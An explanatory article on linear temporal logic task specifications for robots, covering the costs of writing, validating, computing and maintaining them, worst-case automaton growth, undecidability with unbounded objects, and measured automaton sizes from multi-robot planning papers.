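# How the cost of formal task specifications grows as tasks become more open-ended

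## What is a formal task specification, and what makes up its cost?

A formal task specification is a statement of what a machine must do or must never do, written in a language with exact mathematical meaning. Because the meaning is exact, software can check a machine's behaviour against the specification, or compute behaviour that satisfies it. Formal specification comes from computer science, where engineers use it to verify programs and circuits, and roboticists have since adopted it for planning. One of the most widely used languages is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli proposed in 1977 for reasoning about programs.

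*Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks* (Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane, 2025) defines a task as a set of traces, each recording one complete run of the robot. A task specification is a finite description of such a set that lets a computer readily decide whether a given trace belongs to it. Others use the term more broadly. *Specification Engineering* (Chechik, Kang and colleagues) reports that at a week-long research seminar in September 2025, some participants counted nearly every software artefact as a specification, including code, and the group ended up discussing the properties of specifications instead of defining them.

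A short, clearly bounded task usually has a short specification. It is much harder to say how fast the cost rises as tasks get longer, have more exceptions and become less bounded, partly because "cost" and "open-ended" each cover several things.

### A parcel, a laboratory and a warning light

Suppose a robot must deliver a parcel to room 4 and never enter the laboratory while its warning light is on. Writing this down formally starts with atomic propositions, the basic yes-or-no facts that the specification may mention. Three are enough here:

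- *d*: the parcel is in room 4
- *l*: the robot is in the laboratory
- *w*: the warning light is on

Somebody also has to supply a labelling function, the rule or program that decides which propositions hold in each state of the world. For *l*, it might compare the robot's coordinates with a floor plan. For *w*, it might need a camera and an image classifier. The robot changes *l* by moving, but *w* changes independently of the robot. *Context-Triggered Robust MPC for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a paper on robot control, keeps these two kinds of facts in separate sets, with the robot's location in one and facts such as a door's status in another.

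As the world moves on, the labelling function produces a trace: a sequence of sets, each holding the propositions true at that step. LTL formulas describe traces. Besides "and" (∧), "or", "not" (¬) and "if … then" (→), the language has four main operators, which Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) explain in a study of how people misunderstand LTL. G *x* means that *x* holds at every step, F *x* that it holds at some step, now or later, and X *x* that it holds at the next step. *x* U *y* means that *y* holds eventually and *x* holds at every step before that. The delivery task becomes:

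F *d* ∧ G ¬(*l* ∧ *w*)

This means that the parcel is in room 4 at some step, and the robot is never in the laboratory with the light on.

Planning and checking tools commonly translate the formula into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the trace one step at a time. The automaton for this formula needs three states.

- *Undelivered* is the starting state. A step with both *l* and *w* true leads to *violated*. Failing that, a step with *d* true leads to *delivered*. Any other step changes nothing.
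- *Delivered*: a step with both *l* and *w* true leads to *violated*, and any other step changes nothing.
- *Violated*: no step leads out.

The automaton accepts a trace if it eventually reaches *delivered* and stays there. In the trace {*w*}, {}, {*l*}, {*d*}, {*d*}, and so on forever, the robot waits in the corridor while the light is on, the light goes off, and the robot crosses the laboratory and puts the parcel down in room 4. The automaton stays in *undelivered* for three steps, moves to *delivered* at the fourth and never leaves, so it accepts. In the trace {*w*}, {*l*, *w*}, {*d*}, {*d*}, and so on, the robot enters the laboratory while the light is still on. The second step sends the automaton to *violated*, so it rejects the trace even though the robot later delivers the parcel.

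In *Scaling Trusted Autonomy*, a dissertation on robot planning, Quartey (2026) points out that a run that has been safe so far cannot establish that a robot will "never" do something, because the future is unbounded. The usual remedy is to apply the ban only until the robot reaches its goal. For the parcel, this gives ¬(*l* ∧ *w*) U (*d* ∧ ¬(*l* ∧ *w*)), which a finite run can satisfy conclusively, but which does not restrict what the robot does in the laboratory afterwards.

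The word "enter" causes a worse problem. The instruction forbids entering while the light is on, whereas the first formula forbids *being inside* while the light is on. If the light comes on when the robot is halfway across the laboratory, the trace is {}, {*l*}, {*l*, *w*}, {*d*}, and the formula rejects it although the robot entered with the light off. A more literal version of the ban is G((*w* ∧ ¬*l*) → X ¬*l*), which requires that whenever the light is on and the robot is outside, it is still outside at the next step. That version accepts the trace, but it also accepts a robot that enters while the light is off and then stays inside all week with the light on. Which version is right depends on whether the light signals a hazard to anyone inside or only that people should not open the door, and the logic can't determine that.

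### Checking behaviour and computing it

Verification checks whether the behaviour of an existing system, or a model of it, satisfies the specification, while synthesis computes a new controller from the specification. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) describes the standard synthesis procedure. The software translates the formula into an automaton and combines it with a model of the robot in its building. It then searches the combined graph for a path that ends in a suitable loop, and reads the robot's actions off that path. Each combined state records both the situation in the building and the progress of the task. If the floor plan has six places, the light two settings and the parcel two (on the robot or in room 4), the model has 24 states, and combining it with the three-state automaton gives at most 72. A graph of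 that size is easy to search, but the number of states multiplies with every added component, and the automaton can grow exponentially with the size of the formula.

The light complicates the search because the robot does not control it. Tumova and colleagues describe such cases as games, in which the software has to find a strategy that works whatever the other side does. If the laboratory is the only way to room 4 and the light may stay on forever, no strategy exists. The engineer then has to add an assumption about the building, for example G F ¬*w*, meaning that the light goes off again and again. This is enough for the literal "enter" version, since the robot can wait at the door and go in at the first opportunity. In the "being inside" version, the light might come on while the robot is crossing, so the engineer must also assume that it stays off long enough. Somebody has to guarantee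 that the wiring meets whichever assumptions the engineer makes.

Even when synthesis succeeds, Quartey notes, the plan is correct by construction only relative to its specification, its grounding (the link between propositions and the physical world) and its model of the robot's actions. If the image classifier mistakes a lit lamp for a dark one, the robot drives into the laboratory even though the proof is still valid.

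Specifications also differ in how much of a task they cover. The ban G ¬(*l* ∧ *w*) on its own is a safety specification, which describes only what must not happen, so a robot that never leaves its charger satisfies it. Functional correctness, at the other extreme, is the property that a program does everything its full specification requires and nothing else. A full specification of the delivery would have to cover which parcel to deliver, which way up, what to do if room 4 is locked and where to go afterwards.

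A program can also satisfy its specification without doing anything useful. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, describes a specification for a program that finds the common elements of two lists. It required every returned element to occur in both lists and none to occur twice. Expert reviewers had rated the specification "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

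### Four costs

**Writing** a specification takes people's time. They have to write the formula, but they also have to choose the propositions and define the labelling function behind them, which may well be the larger job when the specification is for a robot. Sakçak and colleagues show that the choice of propositions determines which tasks can be specified at all. Suppose the parcel robot has no sensor for the warning light, and the specification can refer only to the robot's own actions and observations. A run with the light on and a run with it off can then look identical, although one is forbidden and the other allowed, and no formula over those propositions can separate them.

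**Validating** means checking whether the specification matches what its author meant. In the tutorial by Tumova and colleagues, a formula meant partly to keep a robot off an epoxy floor ends in ¬G *epoxy*, which requires only that the robot be off the epoxy for at least one step. The intended condition is G ¬*epoxy*, which requires it to be off the epoxy at every step. The two versions differ only in the order of two symbols, and specialists made the mistake while explaining the notation to newcomers. Greenman and colleagues note that there is no safeguard against this sort of slip, since a tool applies whatever property it receives.

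Better tools cannot entirely remove the difficulty of validating a specification. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines a correct formalization as one that admits exactly the behaviours the user intends. Software that can compare two formulas still cannot compare a formula with those behaviours, because only the user knows them. Lahiri regards validation as the central bottleneck for the same reason. Validation can take a lot of effort even for an expert. At the seminar that Chechik and colleagues organised, Pamela Zave presented a formal model of network architecture in which 62 per cent of the code served only to validate the rest.

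**Computing** with the specification takes time and memory, which researchers usually measure in seconds or in states. This part of the cost has the most developed theory, and machines do the work. People can sometimes reduce it by using a less expressive language. Tumova and colleagues describe restricted fragments of LTL for which synthesis takes much less computation, but an author who works in a fragment may have to spend longer rephrasing a requirement until it fits.

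**Keeping the specification current** is a recurring cost. Suppose a second laboratory opens, with its own light. The formula needs two new propositions and one more clause, which take a minute to type, but someone also has to extend the labelling function, run the synthesis again, and check whether the new clause interferes with the old ones (there may now be no permitted route to room 4 when both lights are on). Chechik and colleagues observe that research has focused on tools that take a specification as input, and much less on how people come up with specifications and maintain them as requirements change.

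These costs are hard to predict from one another. A specification written in ten minutes can take a computer a week to process, and one processed in a millisecond can contain an error that takes months to notice.

### What grows when a task becomes open-ended

A task is open-ended if nobody can list all its relevant objects, situations and exceptions beforehand. "Keep the flat tidy" is such a task. It differs from the parcel task in at least four ways: the number of propositions, the interactions between conditions, the number of objects, and the share of the requirement that nobody has stated. These can vary independently, and the cost may grow differently with each.

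Propositions are the easiest part to count. The parcel task has three, which allow eight different labels for a step. *BEHAVIOR* (Srivastava, Li and colleagues, 2021) defines 100 household chores in predicate logic as tests for simulated robots. A chore involves between 3 and 34 objects, 10.5 on average, and its goal expands into as many as 25 basic conditions. Twenty-five independent propositions allow about 33.5 million labels. Keeping a flat tidy involves many such chores and, unlike them, has no end.

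Interactions between conditions can also add to the cost of a specification. In the parcel task, one pair interacts, because being in the laboratory matters only when the light is on. In the flat, the robot should vacuum up crumbs, but not while the baby sleeps, unless the crumbs are broken glass. It should clear the table but leave the half-finished jigsaw, except when guests are coming to dinner. Twenty conditions form 190 pairs, and somebody has to know which ones conflict, even though most never will. A task with many independent conditions could therefore take less work to specify than one with a few that interact heavily.

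The parcel task has one parcel and one laboratory, but a household task can involve any number of objects. As that number grows, the computing cost can rise even if the writing cost stays the same. *HandMeThat* (2023), a benchmark for robots that help people at home, includes in its goal for cleaning up after a meal the condition that for all *x*, if *x* is a table, then *x* is not stained. That condition is equally long for one table or fifty. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) describes how a goal that pairs apples with jars has to be expanded into statements about particular apples and particular jars. Two of each can be paired in two ways, five of each in 120, and ten of each in more than 3.6 million. LTL in the form used above has no "for all" over objects, so every new object needs new propositions, and if the number of objects has no limit, the list of propositions can never be completed.

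That leaves the part of the requirement that nobody has stated. It is small for the parcel, though the trouble with "enter" shows that it is not zero, and it is most of the task for the flat. One way to deal with it is to leave it out. BEHAVIOR's *tidying_bedroom-0*, a formal definition of the chore, starts with two sandals on the floor and a book on the bed. The matching instruction in BEHAVIOR's *Task 18* is to move the book to either nightstand and put the sandals side by side next to the bed. Software can easily check that, but the definition omits most of the open-ended task, such as a glass of water, a charging cable or a coat on the chair. Someone also has to choose which details to include. Srivastava and colleagues supply two definitions for each chore because its meaning can differ by time, place or person, and the larger *BEHAVIOR-1K* (2024) crowdsourced its definitions for 1,000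 activities.

The missing part can also be stored outside the instruction. In *RobotAgentBench* (2026), the task "Tidy the room" comes with a household memory that specifies where belongings go and how to sort the waste. This makes the short instruction checkable, but someone has to fill the memory and update it when the family buys a new shelf. *Housekeep* (2022) argues instead that a robot should not need an explicit goal specification to tidy a house. This saves the work of writing one, but leaves no explicit statement to check the result against.

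Even the word "keep" leaves open how long a mess may last. G *tidy* fails as soon as there is a sock on the floor. G F *tidy* allows a mess to last eleven months, as long as a tidy moment always comes eventually, because LTL specifies the order of steps but not the time between them. Related logics with explicit time limits can express "tidy again within two hours", but the household still has to choose the limit.

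## How fast can automata and state spaces grow with the specification?

The formula for the parcel task has eight symbols, excluding brackets, and its automaton has three states. Other formulas of modest length need far larger automata. Their size depends on what the automaton must record about the past and on which kind of automaton the computation requires.

### Three kinds of automaton

The parcel automaton is deterministic, so each state has exactly one next state for each input. A nondeterministic automaton can have several next states for the same input, and it accepts a trace if at least one series of choices ends in acceptance. An alternating automaton can also split into copies that each read the rest of the trace, and all of the copies must accept. Software can translate any LTL formula into any of the three. The alternating automaton grows linearly with the formula's length, the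 nondeterministic one exponentially and the deterministic one doubly exponentially, according to *On the Translation of Automata to Linear Temporal Logic* (Boker, Lehtinen and Sickert, 2022).

With exponential growth, adding a fixed number of symbols to a formula can double the number of states. With doubly exponential growth, it can square the number of states, so a thousand become a million and a million become a trillion. These are worst cases. No formula needs more states than this, up to constant factors in the exponents, and some formulas need this many.

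The alternating automaton stays small because it has about one state for each part of the formula. It starts to grow when the software replaces its many parallel copies with a single state that records the states of all of them. *A Naturally-Colored Translation from LTL to Parity and COCOA* (Ehlers and Khalimov, 2024) starts from an alternating automaton.

### Ten rooms in any order

Suppose a robot must visit *n* rooms in any order. If r₁ means that the robot is in room 1, and so on, the formula is:

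F r₁ ∧ F r₂ ∧ … ∧ F rₙ

If a robot must visit *n* rooms in any order, an alternating automaton can split into *n* copies at the start, each checking for a visit to one room, so it needs about *n* states. An automaton that can't split has to record in a single state which rooms the robot has visited, so it needs 2ⁿ states, one for each possible set of visited rooms. Going from ten rooms to twenty increases this number from 1,024 to 1,048,576, while the formula grows only from 29 symbols to 59.

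A deterministic automaton for this task needs at least 2ⁿ states. If it had fewer, two different sets of visited rooms would lead to the same state, and some room, say the kitchen, would be in only one of the sets. If the robot then visits every room missing from the set with the kitchen, one history covers all the rooms and the other still lacks the kitchen. The automaton treats the two histories alike, so it gets one of them wrong. Cichoń, Czubak and Jasiński use a similar argument in *Minimal Büchi Automata for Certain Classes of LTL Formulas* to prove that a nondeterministic automaton needs 2ⁿ states as well.

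If the order is fixed, the formula becomes F(r₁ ∧ F(r₂ ∧ … F rₙ)), and *n* + 1 states are enough, because the automaton only has to track how far down the list the robot is. Ten rooms then need eleven states, instead of the 1,024 needed when the robot can visit them in any order. The two formulas contain the same symbols in a different arrangement, so the length of a specification is a poor guide to how much computation it requires.

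Partly ordered tasks need more states than fully ordered ones and fewer than unordered ones. Cichoń and colleagues show that two independent lists of lengths *n* and *m*, each with a fixed order, need (*n* + 1)(*m* + 1) states. Six errands take 7 states as one ordered list, 16 as two ordered lists of three, and 64 in any order. Programs that translate specifications into automata did not always find the smallest one. For the two lists of three, the two programs that Cichoń and colleagues tried produced automata with 25 and 31 states.

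The formula G F r₁ ∧ … ∧ G F rₙ requires a patrol robot to keep visiting every room forever. Its automaton takes only *n* + 1 states, even though the task looks harder than visiting each room once. The automaton can wait for room 1, then room 2, and so on through the list before starting again. It can ignore any visit that comes out of order, because a correct patrol will return to that room later. In the one-off version, the robot may never come back, so the automaton has to record every visit.

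### Recognising a code that has appeared before

In the rooms example, the deterministic automaton is no larger than the nondeterministic one. *The Blow-Up in Translating LTL to Deterministic Automata* (Kupferman and Rosenberg, 2010) gives formulas for which determinism adds a second exponential to the automaton's size. To illustrate, suppose a robot at a door reads a series of codes, each *n* bits long, then a signal, then one last code. The specification accepts the trace if the last code is among the earlier ones.

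Any code can come last, so when the signal comes, the state of a deterministic automaton must determine exactly which codes have appeared. As with the rooms, if two different sets of codes led to the same state, a code belonging to only one of them would get the same verdict after both. There are 2ⁿ codes, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) possible sets. Three bits give 8 codes and 256 sets, five bits give 32 codes and about 4.3 billion sets, and with ten bits the number of sets has 309 digits.

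A nondeterministic automaton needs far fewer states. It picks one of the earlier codes, ignores the others and compares its pick with the last code. A wrong pick does not prevent acceptance, because one successful series of choices is enough. The automaton stores only one code and its place in the sequence, so the number of states is exponential in *n* rather than doubly exponential.

The subset construction is the standard way to remove an automaton's nondeterministic choices, and Kupferman's *Automata Theory and Model Checking* explains it for finite traces. Each state of the new deterministic automaton stands for the set of states the old one could be in at that moment. An automaton with *N* states has 2^*N* such sets, and since *N* may already be exponential in the length of the formula, the result can be doubly exponential. Infinite traces need a more elaborate construction. For example,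 suppose an alarm must ring only finitely often. A nondeterministic automaton can check this by picking a moment after which it allows no more alarms, but the subset construction turns it into an automaton that also accepts traces in which alarm and silence alternate forever. At each silence, some pick is still consistent with the trace so far, but the next alarm rules it out.

The formula for the codes can be short because each position in a code has its own pair of letters. For each position *i*, one short clause requires that if the chosen earlier code contains aᵢ, then aᵢ occurs again after the signal, and likewise for bᵢ, so the formula's length grows in proportion to *n*. Kupferman and Rosenberg note that the best earlier lower bound had √*n* in place of *n* in the upper exponent. Their result shows that the doubly exponential limit is exact up to constant factors.

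Tourneur and Duret-Lutz (2017) computed the smallest deterministic automata for these formulas. For the family whose length grows linearly, they found 12 states for *n* = 1, 82 for *n* = 2 and 2,240 for *n* = 3, but the computer ran out of memory at *n* = 4. These counts exceed 2^(2ⁿ) because the automaton also has to track its place in the current code.

Tourneur and Duret-Lutz had to correct the published formulas before they could run this experiment. In one formula, the clause meant to compare the codes had the form F(# ∧ (… U #)), where # marks the start of a code. An "until" holds immediately if its right-hand side is already true, so any # satisfied the clause and it compared nothing. The formulas fit in half a dozen lines but require a great deal of computation, and the error shows that even formulas this short can be hard to get right.

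A finished controller can also have a very large number of states and still need little memory. Recording which of 32 codes have appeared takes only 32 bits, which have 4.3 billion possible settings. Such a controller is trivial to run, but verifying or constructing it is hard for software that has to examine the settings one by one.

An LTL formula can also be much larger than an equivalent automaton. LTL is inefficient for counting steps because each X operator advances by only one step. Boker and colleagues consider finite traces whose only observable property is their length. An alternating automaton with 2*n* states can accept exactly the traces of length 2ⁿ⁻¹ by working as a binary counter, whereas an LTL formula for the same requirement needs at least 2ⁿ⁻¹ symbols. For 4,096 steps, the automaton needs 26 states and the formula at least 4,096 symbols. Another language would therefore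 be better for specifying exact waiting times.

### Robots multiply the states

As in the parcel example, planning or verification software has to combine the automaton with a model of the world. Sickert (2019), in *A Unified Translation of Linear Temporal Logic to ω-Automata*, notes that almost all algorithms build this combination explicitly or implicitly, so the automaton's size is crucial.

Suppose five robots share a floor divided into 100 cells. One robot has 100 possible positions, two have 10,000 joint positions, and five have 10 billion. Forbidding robots from sharing a cell only reduces this to about 9 billion. Researchers call this rapid growth in the number of states state explosion, and it occurs before anyone has written a specification. If the five robots must together visit twenty rooms in any order, the automaton multiplies the 10 billion by about a million, giving roughly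 10¹⁶ combined states. A computer that examined a billion states per second would need about four months to get through them all, or 33 years if there were a sixth robot.

These totals are upper limits. Some combined states may be unreachable, and many tools store a large set of states as a compact description instead of a list. Splitting the problem reduces the work most. If the five robots had separate tasks and could never get in each other's way, software could plan for each one separately, with 500 positions in total instead of 10 billion. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this for specifications whose parts control different outputs. One smart-home specification from a collection of benchmarks splits into five such parts. A single rule that links all the robots, such as a limit on their total power use,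 would prevent this kind of split. The exceptions and cross-references that make a household task open-ended therefore make more work for the computer as well as for the person writing the specification.

### The cost of synthesis

Verification can use a nondeterministic automaton. *Deterministic Automata for the (F,G)-fragment of LTL* (Křetínský and Esparza, 2012) explains that the software translates the negation of the requirement into an automaton and checks whether any behaviour of the system satisfies the negation. Any such behaviour is a counterexample. The software considers each behaviour as a whole, so the automaton can make choices that only later events justify.

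In synthesis, the controller has to act before it knows what its surroundings will do. A robot at the laboratory door, for example, cannot base its next move on a guess that the warning light will stay off tomorrow. The standard method therefore translates the formula into a deterministic automaton before it solves the game between the controller and its surroundings. *From LTL and Limit-Deterministic Büchi Automata to Deterministic Parity Automata* (Esparza, Křetínský and colleagues, 2017) reports that these automata often grow very fast in practice. Ehlers and Khalimov still described the translation as a bottleneck in 2024.

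Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner worked out the theory of LTL synthesis in the late 1980s. Synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Alur and La Torre, in *Deterministic Generators and Games for Ltl Fragments*, classify games with LTL goals as 2EXPTIME-complete. This means that doubly exponential time is enough to solve them, and that every other problem solvable in doubly exponential time can be efficiently translated into one of these games. The lower bound does not depend on an unproved conjecture such as P ≠ NP, unlike the presumed hardness of many scheduling and routing problems. Every correct algorithm for LTL synthesis must therefore take doubly exponential time on some inputs.

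### How often does the worst case arise?

Theorists prove lower bounds with formulas designed to be hard, and few engineers need a robot to compare codes at a door, so it is unclear how much the bounds matter for specifications that people actually write.

Some of the growth comes from the translator rather than the requirement. Křetínský and Esparza tested a formula with three conditions of the form G F aᵢ → G F bᵢ. Such a condition might require a robot that is asked for a service again and again to keep providing it. An established tool produced an automaton with over a million states, while their own translation produced one with 1,560. Their method only covers formulas built from F, G, "and", "or" and negated propositions, which excludes "next" and "until". Even for these formulas, its worst case is doubly exponential.

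Alur and La Torre found another kind of saving. They show that memory proportional to *d* log *N* is enough to solve certain games, where *N* is the number of states and *d* is the length of the longest path through the game that never repeats a state. The rooms automaton suits this method because the set of visited rooms can only grow. With twenty rooms, it has about a million states, but no path can change state more than twenty times. This reduces the memory needed, but the software may still take a long time to explore the paths.

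GR(1), short for "generalized reactivity of rank 1", goes further by restricting what the author may write. A specification must be a single implication, in which assumptions about the surroundings imply guarantees by the controller. Each side may contain starting conditions, rules that relate one step to the next, and conditions that must come true again and again. The parcel robot's assumption that the warning light keeps turning off, G F ¬*w*, already fits this form. Křetínský and Esparza cite a construction for this fragment by Piterman and colleagues that takes time cubic in the number of states in the game, but that number can still double with every added proposition.

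In exchange, the author gives up the free nesting of temporal operators. GR(1) has no "until", and it can't require the controller to make something eventually hold forever. Even "visit room 1 at some point" can't be written directly. The author usually adds a proposition that means "room 1 visited", a rule that makes it true when the robot enters, and a guarantee that it is true infinitely often. Twenty rooms need twenty such propositions, which have 2²⁰ possible combinations of values, so there are again about a million states, although a tool may now be able to store them compactly. The author also has to encode the robot's memory of visited rooms by hand.

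The newest of these approaches concerns obligations, which are combinations of safety conditions and guarantees. A finite stretch of behaviour can permanently violate a safety condition or permanently fulfil a guarantee. The parcel formula is an obligation because F *d* is a guarantee and G ¬(*l* ∧ *w*) is a safety condition. The rooms formula is also an obligation, but the endless patrol is not.

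Obligations are easier because, in any group of states among which their deterministic automata can circulate forever, either all states are accepting or all are rejecting. Software can minimize such an automaton almost as easily as one for finite traces, and it can solve the resulting game in time proportional to the game's size. Duret-Lutz and colleagues add a compact way of storing the transitions. Their method tests one proposition at a time rather than listing every possible label for a step, and it shares any series of tests that leads to the same result. It also builds the automaton while solving the game, and can stop as soon as it determines whether the starting state is winning. On most of the formula families they tested, the new translation was faster than all the older methods, often by an order of magnitude.

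How widely this helps depends on how common obligations are. Duret-Lutz and colleagues counted at least 262 (27 per cent) among the 959 distinct specifications that the main competition for synthesis tools has collected. In an older catalogue of 55 common patterns for verification, 40 were obligations. But the classifier failed on 296 of the competition's specifications, often because the check would have taken more than a minute, so the proportion among the largest formulas is unknown. The fast method also needs the formula to be in a suitable form, and only 110 of the 959 were. Every obligation has an equivalent formula in that form, but a person or program has to find it.

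The fragment still includes the worst case. The formula for recognising codes expresses an obligation, and Duret-Lutz and colleagues only had to rewrite one clause to put it into the form that the fast method needs. The rewritten formula means the same and is about as long, so its smallest deterministic automaton is still doubly exponential. On these formulas the new translation was slower than one of the old ones. A better algorithm can reduce the work per state and avoid unnecessary states, but it cannot remove states that the requirement makes necessary. Measurements from robot planning can partly show how many of those a typical robot task needs.

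### When the number of objects has no limit

Every example so far has a fixed number of rooms, robots and codes, so in principle the computation always ends. It may not end when the specification refers to "all cups" and the number of cups has no limit. To express such specifications, LTL needs "for all *x*" and "there is an *x*" added to it, where *x* ranges over objects.

A tidying robot with an unlimited supply of cups can act as a general-purpose computer. Suppose it has two trays, one blue and one red, and follows a numbered list of instructions. Some instructions add a cup, such as "put one more cup on the blue tray, then go to instruction 5". Others remove a cup if there is one, such as "if the blue tray is empty, go to instruction 7; otherwise take one cup off and go to instruction 8". The red tray has the same two kinds of instructions. The trays act as counters, and Marvin Minsky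 proved in the 1960s that a machine with two unlimited counters can carry out any computation.

The extended logic can describe each instruction exactly. For instance, one cup joins the blue tray, and nothing else about that tray changes, if:

∃*x* (¬blue(*x*) ∧ X blue(*x*) ∧ ∀*y* (*y* ≠ *x* → (blue(*y*) ↔ X blue(*y*))))

In words, some cup that is not on the tray now will be on it at the next step, and no other cup is added or removed. An author can write one such clause for each instruction, require the robot to start at instruction 1 with empty trays and follow one instruction at a time, and add F *stop*. Some behaviour satisfies the whole specification if and only if the program eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide for every program whether it stops, so no procedure can decide for every such specification whether any behaviour satisfies it. The same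 holds for synthesis, because the robot controls everything in this example and a controller exists exactly when the program stops.

The argument requires that the number of cups has no upper limit, that the specification can compare the same cup at successive steps, and that it can test whether a tray is empty. Unlimited data alone would not be enough. *Symbolic Automata* (Veanes, Ball and colleagues, 2023) extends LTL to conditions on values from infinite domains, such as whole numbers. One of its examples requires that a number *x* is always positive and remains even until it is divisible by 3, as in the sequence 2, 4, 3, 1, 1, 1 and so on. Although *x* can take infinitely many values, the formula still translates into a finite automaton, provided that software can decide whether any value meets a given combination of conditions. This works because each condition concerns the value at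 a single step. The formula therefore cannot require the next value to be one more than the present one, as the tray specification must.

Software may settle a particular specification with "for all" within seconds, even though the general problem is undecidable. Undecidability means that no program can handle all such specifications without sometimes running forever or giving a wrong answer.

A real flat contains a finite number of cups, so an engineer can choose a limit and make the problem decidable again, but state explosion then returns. If each of 100 cups can be on the blue tray, on the red tray or elsewhere, there are 3¹⁰⁰ arrangements, or about 5 × 10⁴⁷. If only the number of cups on each tray matters, there are 5,151 possible states. The engineer can use this smaller state space only if the cups are interchangeable for the task, which they no longer are if one is cracked and has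 to stay off the trays.

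## How large do the automata become in robot planning, and what keeps them small?

A temporal-logic planner computes a robot's route by combining a graph of the building with an automaton built from the task's LTL formula. Robotics papers often report the sizes of both, which gives some idea of how much of the worst-case growth occurs in tasks such as emptying bins and delivering documents.

### From floor plan to route

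Gujarathi and Saha (2021), in *MT*, describe the standard synthesis procedure for a team of robots. The planner divides the workspace into cells and builds a graph for each robot, in which each cell is a node and each possible move is a weighted edge. It combines these graphs into one whose nodes each record the positions of all the robots, then forms the product of this graph and the automaton. Each node of the product is a pair (*s*, *q*), where *s* gives the robots' positions and *q* is a state of the automaton. An edge leads from (*s*, *q*) to (*s′*, *q′*) if the robots can move from *s* to *s′* and the automaton can go from *q* to *q′* on reading the propositions true in *s′*.

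Finally, the planner searches for the loop with the lowest total weight through an accepting node, and for a path from the start to that loop. The robots follow the path once and repeat the loop forever. A task that ends, like the parcel delivery, needs only the path. Because only the robots move in this model, the planner doesn't have to solve a game, and a nondeterministic automaton is enough.

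Gujarathi and Saha measured the product for a task with a five-state automaton, in which two robots repeatedly gather data at the same moment and upload it before gathering more. The product has 9,605 nodes on a 9 × 9 grid, and 9.4 million nodes and 443 million edges on a 40 × 40 grid. Adding a third robot on the small grid raises the number of nodes to 480,254. Since 9,605 is 4 × 49² + 1, the small grid probably has 49 free cells, which would mean that the task multiplies the size by only about four and the rest comes from the map and the number of robots.

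In the same experiments, adding a clause that requires both robots to gather at the same moment reduced the automaton from 12 states to five. With two robots on the small grid, Gujarathi and Saha's planner took 13.6 seconds without the clause and 0.1 seconds with it.

### Combining errands

The specification matters more when a task consists of several errands. Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, simulated six robots in an office of 30 × 7 cells with 14 desks and six meeting rooms. They used three errands:

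- **Bin:** take a full paper bin from a desk to the garbage room, avoiding public areas on the way, and bring it back empty.
- **Documents:** deliver documents from the printer room to three desks, again avoiding public areas.
- **Meeting rooms:** photograph three meeting rooms with the camera off everywhere else, carry a confidential document between two desks, and guide a visitor to a meeting room.

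Luo and Liu wrote each errand and each combination in two ways. The flat version is a single formula. The hierarchical version has a short formula at the top that refers to lower formulas as if they were propositions. Both use a variant of LTL for finite traces. The table gives the number of operators in each version, the size of its automata (summed over all formulas in the hierarchy) and the average planning time over 20 runs with random starting positions.

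| Task | Operators: flat / hierarchical | Flat: nodes, edges | Hierarchical: nodes, edges | Time: flat / hierarchical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bin | 18 / 19 | 17, 39 | 12, 13 | 14 s / 5 s |
| Documents | 24 / 35 | 56, 326 | 20, 31 | 40 s / 7 s |
| Meeting rooms | 35 / 52 | 180, 1,749 | 30, 49 | over 1 h / 15 s |
| Bin and documents | 43 / 57 | 868, 12,654 | 36, 49 | over 1 h / 16 s |
| Bin and meeting rooms | 54 / 74 | 2,555, 69,858 | 46, 67 | over 1 h / 48 s |
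| Documents and meeting rooms | 60 / 90 | 6,056, 325,745 | 54, 85 | over 1 h / 43 s |
| All three | 79 / 111 | none within 1 h | 70, 112 | over 1 h / 90 s |

When two errands are combined, the lengths of their flat formulas add up, but the sizes of their automata come close to multiplying. The flat automata for the documents and the meeting rooms have 56 and 180 nodes, which multiply to 10,080, and the automaton for both errands has 6,056. In the hierarchy, the nodes add up to 54, with 20 for the documents, 30 for the meeting rooms and four for the formula that joins them. If flat automata kept growing at the same rate, one for all three errands would have about 100,000 nodes.

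The planning times are weaker evidence than the automaton sizes. For the flat formulas, Luo and Liu used an older planner, which they reimplemented because its code was not public. In four of the five failures in the table, the automaton was built, but the planner got stuck working out which parts of the task different robots could do independently. It does this by going through all possible runs of the automaton, so a flat planner that avoids this step might have solved some of these tasks.

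A second experiment is more convincing because it uses the same planner throughout. Luo and Liu started from the hierarchy for all three errands and merged its lower formulas step by step. After three mergers, the automata grew from 70 nodes and 112 edges to 105 nodes and 430 edges. The average time rose from 90 to 309 seconds, and 7 of the 20 runs exceeded an hour. A fourth merger increased the automata to 261 nodes and 2,133 edges, and the planner no longer found a plan in time.

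Even a small automaton can take a long time to build. Luo and Liu cite an earlier study in which a robot had to collect five keys and then open five doors. The automaton had only 65 nodes and 792 edges, but a laptop took about half an hour to generate it from the task specification.

### Why the hierarchical form is smaller

A hierarchy can shorten the formula, shrink the automaton or do both. A warehouse task in *Decomposition-based Hierarchical Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) shows the two effects separately. One robot has to collect items from the furniture and outdoor sections in either order, then from health and grocery, then from electronics and pet supplies. After that it goes to the packing area and back to the dock.

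The flat formula requires each stop with an F and then has to rule out every wrong order. Between the first pair of sections and the second, this takes four clauses:

¬*health* U *furniture*
¬*health* U *outdoor*
¬*grocery* U *furniture*
¬*grocery* U *outdoor*

The second and third pairs need four more, and another two prevent the robot from packing before it has visited the third pair. These ten clauses account for 30 of the formula's 45 operators. The hierarchy instead gives each group a name:

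*A* = F *furniture* ∧ F *outdoor*
*B* = F *health* ∧ F *grocery*
*C* = F *electronics* ∧ F *pet*
*D* = F(*pack* ∧ F *dock*)

The top formula then states the order once, as F(*A* ∧ F(*B* ∧ F(*C* ∧ F *D*))). The whole specification has 19 operators. If each group had ten sections instead of two, the flat formula would need 100 ordering clauses between each group and the next, while the top formula would stay the same.

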